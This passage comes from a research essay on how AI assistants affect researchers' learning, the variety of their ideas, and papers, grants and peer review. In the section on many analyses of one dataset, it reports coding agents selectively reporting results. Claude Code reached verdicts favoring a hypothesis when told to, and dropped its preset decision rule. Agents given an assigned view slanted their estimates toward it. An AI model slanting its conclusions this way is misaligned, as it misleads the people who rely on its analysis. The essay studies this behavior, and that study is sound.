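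Liu and colleagues suggest that people persist less because quick answers change their sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort begins to feel excessive. If that also happens in research, a reviewer who has read nine short summaries might be less patient with the appendix of the tenth paper. But someone whose name is on a review has more reason to continue than the participants in these experiments, who were paid the same however many problems they solved and could skip problems without penalty.

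### Ways of using an assistant that preserved learning

In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61 percent of the people with an assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about as many as people who never had an assistant. Participants who had ignored the assistant altogether solved 89 percent, far more than the group that never had one. Having an assistant they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same may be true to some extent of those who asked for hints, so their higher score doesn't establish that asking for hints protects people.

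*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the Anthropic trial in which developers who used AI scored 50 percent on a quiz and those who coded by hand scored 67 percent. The 52 participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used before. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, could write the full solution to both tasks. Even so, the people who had it were not significantly faster on average, because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

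Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted those with the assistant into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
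| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The developers who asked the assistant to find their errors were the slowest and learned the least. People without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. Participants could still learn when they got code from the assistant, as the two highest scorers did before questioning it about the result. But each group had only two to seven people, so one unusually good or bad quiz could move an average a long way, and participants had again chosen their own approach.

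Bastani and colleagues offer firmer evidence that the kind of help matters, because they randomly assigned students to GPT Tutor or GPT Base. Help written by AI can also teach people more than working alone. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received ChatGPT's hints on mathematics problems improved by 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent for those without help.

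The coding trial is closer to our reviewer's situation than the school trials are. Its participants were mostly experienced programmers who had to learn something new in their own field, and she is an experienced reader who has to learn what is in ten unfamiliar papers. Participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

### How long the loss lasts

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the task, and Liu and colleagues tested people as soon as they lost access to the assistant. Neither result shows whether months of use would make a reviewer worse at judging papers.

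The evidence over longer periods is mixed. In *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, 50 undergraduates practiced essay writing with or without a language model, then wrote without one 14 days later. The model group scored slightly higher, 6.50 against 6.23, but with so few students the result is compatible with anything from a 1.6-point advantage for that group to a 1.1-point disadvantage. By contrast, *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. Nobody assigned those students to use ChatGPT, so other changes over the same years may have contributed.

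Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of working professionals by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which examined whether endoscopists, who check patients' bowels for early signs of cancer, lose skill after exposure to AI. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's coding trial failed to gain a new skill, whereas endoscopists might lose one they already have. Only a loss of existing skill would mean that an assistant can make an experienced reviewer worse at reading papers, and an hour-long experiment cannot detect that kind of decline.

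### Notebooks, search engines and the extended mind

Nearly all of these experiments measured what people could do after the tool was taken away, but researchers seldom have to work without their tools. Researchers also offload mental work all the time by writing down measurements, letting a computer do the arithmetic and looking up what they have forgotten. Few people think a scientist has lost her independence because she can't do a regression by hand.

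Some philosophers go further. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. They reasoned that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, then he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. On this view, testing a researcher without her AI assistant is like testing Otto without his notebook, and a low score shows only that the experimenters took away part of what she thinks with. While she has the assistant, it frees her attention for harder questions, such as whether the experiments in the ten papers measure deception at all.

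The essay experiment gives this reply some support. People who searched the web could quote their essays about as well as people who had no tools, so using an outside source did not in itself weaken their memory. Stanković and colleagues note that this contradicts the idea that more delegation always means more cognitive debt. But the searchers still had to choose among sources and write their own sentences, and ChatGPT could do both for its users.

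An AI summary also differs from Otto's notebook because Otto decided what to write in it. Our reviewer's own notes contain what she selected after seeing the whole paper, but a model selects what goes into a summary, and if she hasn't read the paper, she cannot tell what was left out. A calculator doesn't pose this problem because it is almost never wrong, and a rough estimate will expose most typing mistakes. But she has to read the paper to check a summary for omissions.

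Even if offloading makes each researcher better at her job, it may not make the group better. Suppose each of thirty papers has one serious flaw. In a week, our reviewer can either read ten of the papers and find 60 percent of their flaws, or read summaries of all thirty, which mention 30 percent of the flaws. She finds six flaws by reading the papers and nine by reading the summaries, so the summaries are better for her. Now suppose there are four reviewers. If they all read the same ten papers and miss flaws independently, they find 9.7 flaws between them on average. If they all read the same summaries, they still find only nine. If they divide the thirty papers so that each has at least one reader, they find about twenty. These rates are invented, but they show how researchers could be right that an assistant helps them while their field catches fewer errors.

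An experiment to tell useful offloading from harmful offloading would have to let people keep their tools. Experimenters could give researchers papers with known flaws and the same number of hours, randomly assigning some to read the papers and take notes and giving the others AI summaries. Everyone could use any tool when making the final judgment. If the summaries free attention for harder work, the people who received them should find at least as many flaws as the readers do. If they find fewer, the loss matters even when people have an assistant available. The experimenters could also record which flaws each person missed, to see whether the summaries made people's errors more alike. To find out whether the skill of spotting flaws fades, they would need to keep each group working the same way for months and then test everyone on new papers.

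They might struggle to find people willing to work unaided for that long. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second pilot despite explicit warnings. The team did not confirm that people were following the rules until it had moved to another recruitment platform and begun recording their screens.

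## Experiments on whether AI help makes people's work more alike

Researchers who read AI summaries might each find as many flaws as before but all find the same ones. But few experiments on homogenization compare people's errors. Most use tasks with no correct answer, such as writing a story or proposing a hypothesis, and compare the work itself. Their results depend partly on how they measure similarity.

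### How to measure similarity

The most common method converts each text into an embedding, the kind of list of numbers that Abdulhai and colleagues used to compare essay drafts. Researchers treat the list as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions and compare two texts by the angle between their arrows:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If each text had only two numbers, texts with the numbers (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96. The group's similarity is the average score over every pair of texts. Subtracting it from 1 gives the average distance, which is larger when the texts are more varied.

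The other common method is to count distinct ideas. A person or a model decides which ideas duplicate one another, and the researchers divide the number of distinct ideas by the total. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) uses both methods, which can give conflicting results. If a group's ten ideas are five copies each of two unrelated ideas, the average distance could be as high as 0.56, even though only two are distinct. Ten different proposals on one narrow topic might have an average distance of only 0.3.

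Neither method shows whether people judged alike. "The evidence supports the claim" and "the evidence does not support the claim" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings will usually be close, although an editor would act on them in opposite ways. These tasks also have no correct answers, so a similarity of 0.8 between two reviews can't be used as the correlation between their errors in the formula for the effective number of judgments.

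AI revision can make texts more alike in form while making the views in them more varied. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model revise each of 1,375 student essays under three different instructions. GPT-5 then scored the originals and the revisions on six features of structure. Variance in cohesion, the way a text ties its sentences and paragraphs together, fell by 70 to 78 percent, but the number of perspectives the essays considered varied more. Depth of argument also varied more when the model was asked to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments, though it varied less under the other instructions. No student took part in the revisions, so the study doesn't show which changes students would accept.

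### Better stories that resemble one another

In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write short stories. Some wrote alone, some could get one story idea from an AI model, and the rest could get up to five. Jason Lee (2026) reports in the Korean article *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* that 600 readers then rated the stories. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than stories by people who wrote alone, and the least creative writers gained the most.

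But the AI-assisted stories were also more alike. With one AI idea, similarity rose by 10.7 percent of the range found among stories written alone, and with up to five it rose by 8.9 percent, so offering more ideas restored little of the lost variety. The content of the ideas may matter more. In *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026), people's stories stayed about as varied as unaided ones when the AI plots came from ten deliberately different personas.

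Rating each story individually could not have revealed the loss of variety. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with research ideas. An idea's novelty score is lower when it overlaps with past work, but not when it overlaps with other ideas from the same model. A funder who scores twenty proposals one at a time could rate them all novel without noticing that twelve propose the same experiment.

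In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 measurements from 19 studies to see whether the pattern holds more widely. Each study compared people who used generative AI with people who worked alone. The statistical model accounted for the fact that measurements from the same study were not independent evidence.

The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), found that AI users' work was more alike than unaided work by 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a score from the AI group would be higher than one from the unaided group 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI made no difference. Journals' tendency to publish striking results did not explain the effect. Its size is less certain, because an earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), put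 the loss of diversity at 0.86 standard deviations.

The effect also varied with the task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the meta-analysis, reports that the effect is strongest when people propose solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation, and weaker in open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer plausible answers, so the suggestions a model makes most often may cover more of them. This is a concern for research, where people usually work on defined problems.

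In a smaller set of studies comparing work from before and after AI tools became common, essays and artworks also became slightly more alike. In another small set, people's ideas stayed more similar on new tasks after they stopped using AI. Dolan notes that both results are tentative because they rest on few studies. If the second result is right, an assistant could affect even the work a researcher does without it, as the biased program did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces.

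The most likely source of the similarity is the models' own output. Wenger and Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 102 people and 22 chatbots. A typical chatbot did as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. Answers from models made by the same company were even more alike, according to PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*. Their study included a human comparison, which the one using metaphors about time lacked. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports the same pattern in five datasets of ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4, with differences from people of 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. Most of that range is well above 0.334, perhaps because people who use AI restore some of the variety by choosing among its suggestions and adding their own, although the tasks also differed.

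### Hypotheses for scientists' own papers

Writing stories and listing uses for a paperclip are very different from doing research. The largest test with scientific material is by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before formal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. They left out the main repository for computer science and mathematics, partly because models have trained on its papers and might recall the hypotheses. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about alignment research.

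For each paper, a model extracted the puzzle the scientists had set out to solve, the background to it and the hypotheses they had proposed. The team discarded background that came too close to revealing those hypotheses. It then asked each of 26 models to propose as many hypotheses for the puzzle as the scientists had. Nineteen were ordinary chat models and seven were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The team then sent the scientists five of the models' hypotheses for their own paper, chosen to be as different as possible. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

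The chat models' hypotheses for a given paper were the most alike. Reasoning models covered a wider range, and their variety did not differ significantly from that of the human authors. The result held with a second embedding model and with other ways of mapping the ideas. This is encouraging for newer models, but each paper had only one team of authors, so the study can't make the comparison that matters for a field's independence, which is with the range of answers twenty unconnected teams would have given to the same puzzle.

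All 26 models proposed null hypotheses far less often than the scientists, who did so in 0.8 percent of papers. A null hypothesis, as Bao and colleagues use the term, is a prediction that an expected effect is absent, for example that a drug does not change survival. Even a system that could search the web rarely proposed one. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the scientists had predicted no effect, none of the models did.

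The cause may be the scientific literature, where positive findings are much more common than null ones. Models can also learn to agree with users in post-training, but this seems a weaker explanation, because models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. A laboratory could not fix the problem by switching to another of these models. The harm is harder to judge, because a lack of null hypotheses need not mean a lack of null results. A scientist who tests whether a drug improves survival can still find that it doesn't. The risk is greater for studies that a scientist would start only because she doubted an accepted effect.

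Scientists' own preferences could narrow the range of hypotheses further. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more likely to be true than another, her willingness to pursue it rose by about 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for an extra point for novelty. Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues suggest that this could explain why published science shows signs of narrowing even though reasoning models produce varied hypotheses, since a varied list does little to broaden a field if everyone picks the familiar ones. However, the participants knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and they reported only what they would be willing to pursue, not what they later did.

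Using another model to choose among the hypotheses would not have reproduced the scientists' judgments. Three model judges rated the same hypotheses, and their ratings had a correlation of no more than 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension, so they accounted for at most about 12 percent of the variation. Scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the judges rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores barely helped. The two judges for which the study reports averages also gave the models' hypotheses higher novelty scores than the authors' own, 7.30 versus 6.20 and 6.67 versus 4.36 on a nine-point scale.

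A smaller model that the team trained on the scientists' ratings did better. On pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist had rated as more novel 69 percent of the time. Bao and colleagues compare this with conference reviewers, who agreed with one another on 61 percent of pairs of papers. The comparison is loose because the model predicted one person's ranking of ideas about her own paper, while the reviewers were different people judging whole submissions.

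The team then looked for similar patterns in the abstracts of almost 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that never said an effect or difference was absent had been falling, perhaps because of reforms such as preregistration, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It rose more in medicine, where AI is more common. The average position of each field in embedding space also moved faster after 2022, and medical papers eventually became less spread out in that space.

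The timing fits the survey, but the analysis does not identify which papers used AI, and other things changed in those years. Bao and colleagues tested whether AI editing removes null statements by having a model polish 100,000 abstracts written in 2019. The share of null statements stayed the same, so AI editing alone probably did not remove them. Scientists may have chosen different questions, or used larger datasets in which more effects reach statistical significance.

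### Research proposals from AI agents

A second large test had a less favorable result for variety. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science with five agent systems, programs that let a model search the literature and revise its proposals. They ran each system with five different models. The systems were told to produce novel ideas, in one case ideas "unlike anything seen before". Each idea started from five related papers.

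The average distance between AI ideas in an area was 0.554, which was 7.5 percent less than the 0.599 between human papers. This gap appeared in all of the twelve fields except mathematics. The AI ideas were also closer to the five starting papers than later human papers that cited those papers were. But the design may account for some of the narrowing. An idea that combines five papers will tend to lie between them, and so nearer the middle of the field than the papers themselves. Ideas written to a common template may also look more alike than papers by different people.

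The same data show that moving away from existing work is not enough to produce variety, because proposals can all move away from it in the same direction. Agent Laboratory, the agent system that moved furthest from its starting papers, also produced the ideas that were most alike.

The findings on variety may differ because the studies used different human baselines. Bao and colleagues compared the models with the team that wrote a single paper, while Tang and Yang compared them with many papers by different teams, which are likely to vary more. If so, a reasoning model could match the variety of one research team without matching that of a whole field.

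### Many analyses of one dataset

Scientists who agree on a question and have the same data still have to decide whom to include, what to measure and which statistical model to fit. In a 2022 project, Breznau and colleagues gave 73 teams identical survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

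Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two coding agents, Claude Code running on Opus 4.7 and Codex running on GPT-5.5. Each analyzed the data twenty times, with no memory of earlier runs. The researchers compared the results with those of twenty of the human teams, picked at random. Claude Code fitted 1,058 statistical models in total, Codex 359 and the human teams 342. The agents' estimates were mostly consistent with the human ones, and the most common result in every group was an effect not significantly different from zero.

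Alizadeh and colleagues found that both agents' methods were at least as varied as people's, but on one of their measures Codex's statistical models were more alike than people's. The team recorded 174 yes-or-no decisions for each model, such as whether it included a certain country, and calculated the Jaccard similarity of every pair, which is the number of decisions that were yes in both models divided by the number that were yes in at least one. If one analysis includes Spain, France and Italy and another includes France, Italy and Japan, they share two of four countries and score 0.5. The typical score was about 0.45 for two models built by people or two built by Claude Code, but 0.70 for two built by Codex. Both agents also tended to use a narrower set of countries than people did.

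A larger test showed shared habits more clearly. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one fund. The agents disagreed, but they used a narrower range of methods than human teams had. For example, all 150 agents estimated a trend line, while 58 percent of the human teams had calculated relative changes. The wording of the instructions may have favored a trend line, however.

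The choice of model often determined the method. To measure market efficiency, all 50 agents on Opus 4.6 used one statistic, while 87 percent of the 100 agents on Sonnet 4.6 used another. Whether agents found that trading volume had grown depended on how they measured it. Dollar volume rose by 6.1 percent a year, but share volume fell by 4.6 percent. Sixty of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 Codex agents in a follow-up. If 35 research groups had all used Codex, a reader would have seen near-unanimous agreement that volume was falling, and that agreement would have come almost entirely from one default setting.

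### Variety of method and discipline of verdict

An analysis can go wrong after the calculations are finished, when researchers interpret the results. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore separate the design of an analysis from its verdict. Design covers the choice of data, measures and statistical models. Variety helps at this stage because trying several defensible methods shows whether the result depends on the method chosen. The verdict turns the estimates into a conclusion, and it should follow a rule chosen before anyone sees the results. For example, researchers could agree to call the hypothesis supported only if at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant.

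Without a rule for drawing conclusions, more varied analyses give a biased analyst more results to choose from. Suppose an agent runs fifty analyses, of which ten show that immigration reduces support for social policy and forty show no clear effect. Under the four-of-six rule, it would have to report that the evidence does not support the hypothesis. Without the rule, it could base its conclusion on the ten and still report every number correctly.

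To test both stages, Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the twenty runs with two altered versions of the instructions. In one, they told the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support. In the other, they told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis.

| Instruction | Claude Code runs that found support | Codex runs that found support |
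|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

When Claude Code was told to find support, the share of its verdicts in favor rose from 10 to 90 percent, but its estimates barely changed. The share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude Code left out its rule for reaching a verdict more often than it loosened the rule, which was rare. It quoted a rule set in advance in half of its conclusions in the neutral runs, but in only a tenth of its conclusions in the runs where it was told to find support.

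Claude Code did roughly what the instruction asked, so this is not evidence that it slants its conclusions unprompted. Codex's conclusions hardly changed, and nobody gave the human teams such an instruction. The experiment does show that varied methods do not guarantee independent conclusions. Four laboratories that each told Claude Code to look for support could use different countries, measures and statistical models and still reach the same conclusion, which would look to a reader like an especially convincing replication.

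An agent may not need such a direct instruction. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used data from the same survey program. They gave Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration view and asked for a rigorous analysis in both cases. The two groups of agents reported estimates that differed in the direction of their assigned views, and the gap was 72 percent as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even when the team scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes. In a sample of 40 reports on this and three other topics, a majority of expert reviewers found no major error in 31.

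This seems to contradict the finding by Alizadeh and colleagues that a stated belief changed neither estimates nor verdicts. The results may differ because the agents had to report different things. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit a hundred models over ten rounds, see the results after each round, and then choose one model to report. The gap between agents with opposite views was close to zero in the first round, grew as they decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose what to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from a run, which would hide any slant in the final choice. They also compared believers with neutral agents instead of with agents of the opposite view, and used a newer AI model.

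If Miao and colleagues are right, researchers who use the same tool may each get an analysis that supports the view they already held and passes review, so they will not necessarily reach the same conclusion. Researchers with different views would then stay as divided as before, while those who already agreed would appear to have separate confirmation of their view.

AI agents can also converge by copying. In the trading experiment, agents revised their first analyses after receiving written reviews from other AI agents, but the spread of their estimates hardly changed. After they saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80 to 99 percent within the groups of methods that converged. The agents had not found a better method, since many switched in opposite directions. Of those who had measured trading volume in dollars, 87 percent switched to shares, while 68 percent of those who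 had measured it in shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao describe this as agreement on whom to copy.

### Which kinds of work grow alike

In the experiments with people, the evidence of convergence is strongest for ideas that solve a defined problem. But the tasks in those experiments were mostly creative, and the large tests of research ideas had models working alone. Scientists may produce more varied work than the model does if they bring their own questions and reject most suggestions, but less varied work if they accept the most plausible ones. In data analysis, the agents did not all use one standard method, but models often shared a default on the choice that determined the answer.

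Results for newer models are mixed. Reasoning models proposed more varied hypotheses than chat models, and Opus 4.7 tried many more analyses than human teams. But GPT-5.4, the only one of the five models in Tang and Yang's test that was not openly released, produced the narrowest range of ideas, about 11 percent below human papers on the same measure. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so current ones may behave differently. There is no strong reason to expect greater ability alone to make their output more varied. A model that is better at finding the most promising approach may recommend it to everyone who asks, leaving them in the position of Kitcher's chemists.

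## What papers, grants and peer reviews show

Papers, grant proposals and peer reviews, unlike the experiments, show what working scientists produced as AI tools spread. But nobody assigned these scientists to use AI, and few reported whether they did. Researchers who study these documents therefore have to infer who used AI, then separate its effect from those of other changes in the same years.

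### AI as a research method

The largest study mostly covers uses of AI other than drafting or summarizing. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later published, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, the papers that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first research project 1.37 years earlier.

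However, AI papers as a group covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues converted each paper to an embedding, then drew 1,000 random samples of AI papers and 1,000 of other papers, with 1,000 papers in each sample. For each sample, they measured the distance from the average position to the farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers.

They also measured how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. Ten papers that cite the same earlier one form 45 pairs. If one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, the rate is 20 percent. The rate was 22 percent lower when the earlier paper used AI.

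The study counted only 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent, as using AI. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few, and neural networks that analyze images. A paper written entirely by ChatGPT would not count unless its title or abstract mentioned this, so the study is poor evidence about drafting help. The patterns also held among 4.8 million papers published since 2023, but the study defined AI papers the same way there.

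The study is more relevant to Messeri and Crockett's prediction that research suited to AI tools would multiply. AI papers were more common in topics whose papers often mention data, and this correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. The 4.63 percent is a difference between equally large samples of AI papers and other papers. It does not mean that science as a whole shrank by that much, and AI papers are too small a share of papers to have plausibly caused that. Papers that share any method probably cluster to some extent, so a comparison with papers that used another technique, such as electron microscopy, would be more informative. The papers that cited a given AI paper were spread 3.46 percent wider than those that cited a non-AI paper.

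Hao and colleagues interpret the drop in mutual citation as a sign that many teams are working on the same popular problems with little contact. This wastes effort if the teams could have studied something else, but teams that do not know of each other's work also provide independent checks when they study the same question.

### How researchers detect AI text

Researchers studying AI drafting help have to detect it in the text. One method estimates how much of a large collection came from AI without classifying any single document. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, compared texts by experts with texts by a model to find which words were more common in each. Suppose "intricate" appears in 1 of every 100 human sentences and 6 of every 100 AI sentences. If it appears in 2 of every 100 sentences in a new collection, about a fifth of the collection's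 sentences probably came from AI, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2. The real method combines many words. Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024.

This method assumes that people's and models' word choices stay the same. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) studied all 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction since 1982, and found that words typical of AI became much more frequent around 2024, then faded. The estimate of AI use rises if scientists who don't use AI pick up such words from their reading, and falls if AI users delete them.

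Other tools, called classifiers, label individual documents. Older ones perform badly on scientific prose. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) reports that one tool labeled 18 of 100 original abstracts as AI text, and 22 of the same 100 after DeepSeek polished them. Newer commercial classifiers do much better. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Saha, Juneja and colleagues tested several on reviews that people wrote before 2018 and on AI versions with varying amounts of human input.

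| Classifier | Human reviews labeled AI | Human reviews polished by AI, labeled AI | Fully AI reviews labeled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 3.1% | 98.3% |
| GPTZero | 1% | 3.4% | 95.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (free) | 0.2% | 4.6% | 70% |

The figures for human reviews may be too favorable to the commercial tools, because their developers could have trained them on these public reviews.

Random labeling errors usually make a real difference look smaller, because they put some human texts in the AI group and some AI texts in the human group. Errors that depend on the content can make a difference appear where there is none. For example, a detector that mistakes conventional phrasing for AI writing will make AI-assisted work look more conventional, even if AI doesn't make writing more conventional.

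### More papers, and a weaker sign of quality

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025) applied the word-frequency method to the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. It counted a scientist as having adopted a language model once one of her abstracts showed strong enough signs of AI. It then compared her output before and after with that of similar scientists who showed none. After adoption, output was 36 percent higher on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53 percent on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 percent on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

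The gains were larger for scientists who probably write in a second language. The researchers guessed this from institutions and from names, which are a crude guide to language. Output rose by 43 to 89 percent among scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24 to 46 percent among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. If poor English had kept good scientists out of the literature, their arrival would add judgments from people with different training.

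The extra papers also need reviewers. If every scientist wrote 36 percent more papers and total reviewing time stayed the same, each paper would get about 26 percent less reviewing time.

The true increase may be smaller than these figures. Scientists who post more papers have more chances to be flagged for AI use. The method can also date adoption only to a month in which a scientist posted a paper, so adoption tends to appear to start in a productive period. The researchers acknowledge that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity.

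The measure of quality was whether a preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among preprints without signs of AI, longer words and sentences went with a higher chance of publication, but among AI-assisted preprints they went with a lower one. Reviewers' scores showed the same reversal for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

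This shows that sophisticated prose no longer indicates careful work when AI may have written it, not that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. The study warns that editors and reviewers may instead rely more on an author's reputation or institution. That would be a new source of correlated errors, because all reviewers of a paper from a famous laboratory would use the same clue.

The study's evidence on reading is more encouraging. Adopters became 12 percent more likely to cite books, and they cited slightly newer works with slightly fewer citations. The researchers also analyzed 246 million visits to arXiv papers. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023, visitors from Bing opened books 26 percent more often relative to visitors from Google. This comparison does not depend on detecting AI text, although people who came to Bing to try the chatbot may already have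 had different interests.

These results seem to conflict with the test by Alemohammad and colleagues, in which models favored the most-cited papers. But those models chose from a fixed panel of thirty papers, whereas a search tool can show a scientist books she would not otherwise have found.

### Grant proposals closer to funded work

Narrowing in grant proposals could matter more than narrowing in papers, because funding determines which studies take place. For *The Rise of Large Language Models* (*PNAS*, 2026), Qian, Wen and colleagues obtained from two US universities about 5,700 confidential proposals that scientists had submitted to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), including rejected ones. They also analyzed the public abstracts of about 131,000 grants from the two agencies.

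The team estimated what share of each abstract's sentences AI had modified, then calculated the abstract's average distance in embedding space from everything the same agency had funded the year before. An abstract near the middle of what the agency funds therefore scores low, even if it resembles no single earlier grant. The team ranked the distances within each year and compared each scientist's abstracts with one another, so stable differences between scientists could not explain the result.

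Grant abstracts with more AI involvement were slightly closer to recently funded work at both NSF and NIH. At NSF, abstracts with high AI involvement (the 75th percentile) ranked about 5 percentile points lower in distinctiveness than those with low involvement (the 25th percentile), for example at the 45th percentile instead of the 50th. At NIH, the difference was about 4 points.

Qian and colleagues tested whether AI had only made the wording more conventional. They had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and found that the abstracts' average distinctiveness hardly changed. The projects in proposals with more AI involvement therefore seem to have been more typical. Either AI led scientists to those projects, or scientists used it more when they already had a safe project in mind.

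At NIH, the same difference in AI involvement was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. NIH grants with more AI involvement also led to about 5 percent more papers in their first year or two, but did not lead to significantly more papers that were highly cited. At NSF, AI involvement was not significantly linked to either funding or the number of papers. If reviewers favor proposals near the middle and AI helps scientists write such proposals, each year's grants could shift where the middle lies the next year. Three years of data are too few to show whether this is happening.

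### A fifth of the reviews at one conference

Peer review relies on separate judgments, and ICLR makes its reviews public. In November 2025 the AI-detection company Pangram ran its classifier on the reviews for the 2026 conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. Pangram sells the software and benefits from attention to the problem, but in a control test on ICLR reviews from 2022, the classifier labeled none as fully AI-generated.

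Errors on polished text cannot account for most of the 21 percent. Even if all the other reviewers had used AI to polish their reviews, and Pangram had mislabeled 3.1 percent of those, the true share would still be about 19 percent. Reviews in which a person supplied the main points and AI expanded them are a bigger source of uncertainty. Saha and colleagues think the 21 percent probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement. This matters for independence because a reviewer who reads the paper and lists her objections has reached her own judgment, even if AI writes the sentences.

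ICLR papers had about four reviews each. If AI reviews were spread at random, about one paper in five would have received two or more of them, and its editor could have mistaken the agreement between those reviews for independent confirmation.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared 18,000 of these reviews, two for each of 9,000 papers. Pangram had classified one review of each paper as fully human and the other as fully AI. Because every paper had both kinds of review, differences between papers cannot explain the results. The AI reviews' scores were higher on average, by a full point according to the abstract but by only 0.3 according to the results (4.43 versus 4.13). If a paper has four reviews, replacing a human review with an AI one would therefore raise its average score by less than 0.1, which would matter only for borderline papers.

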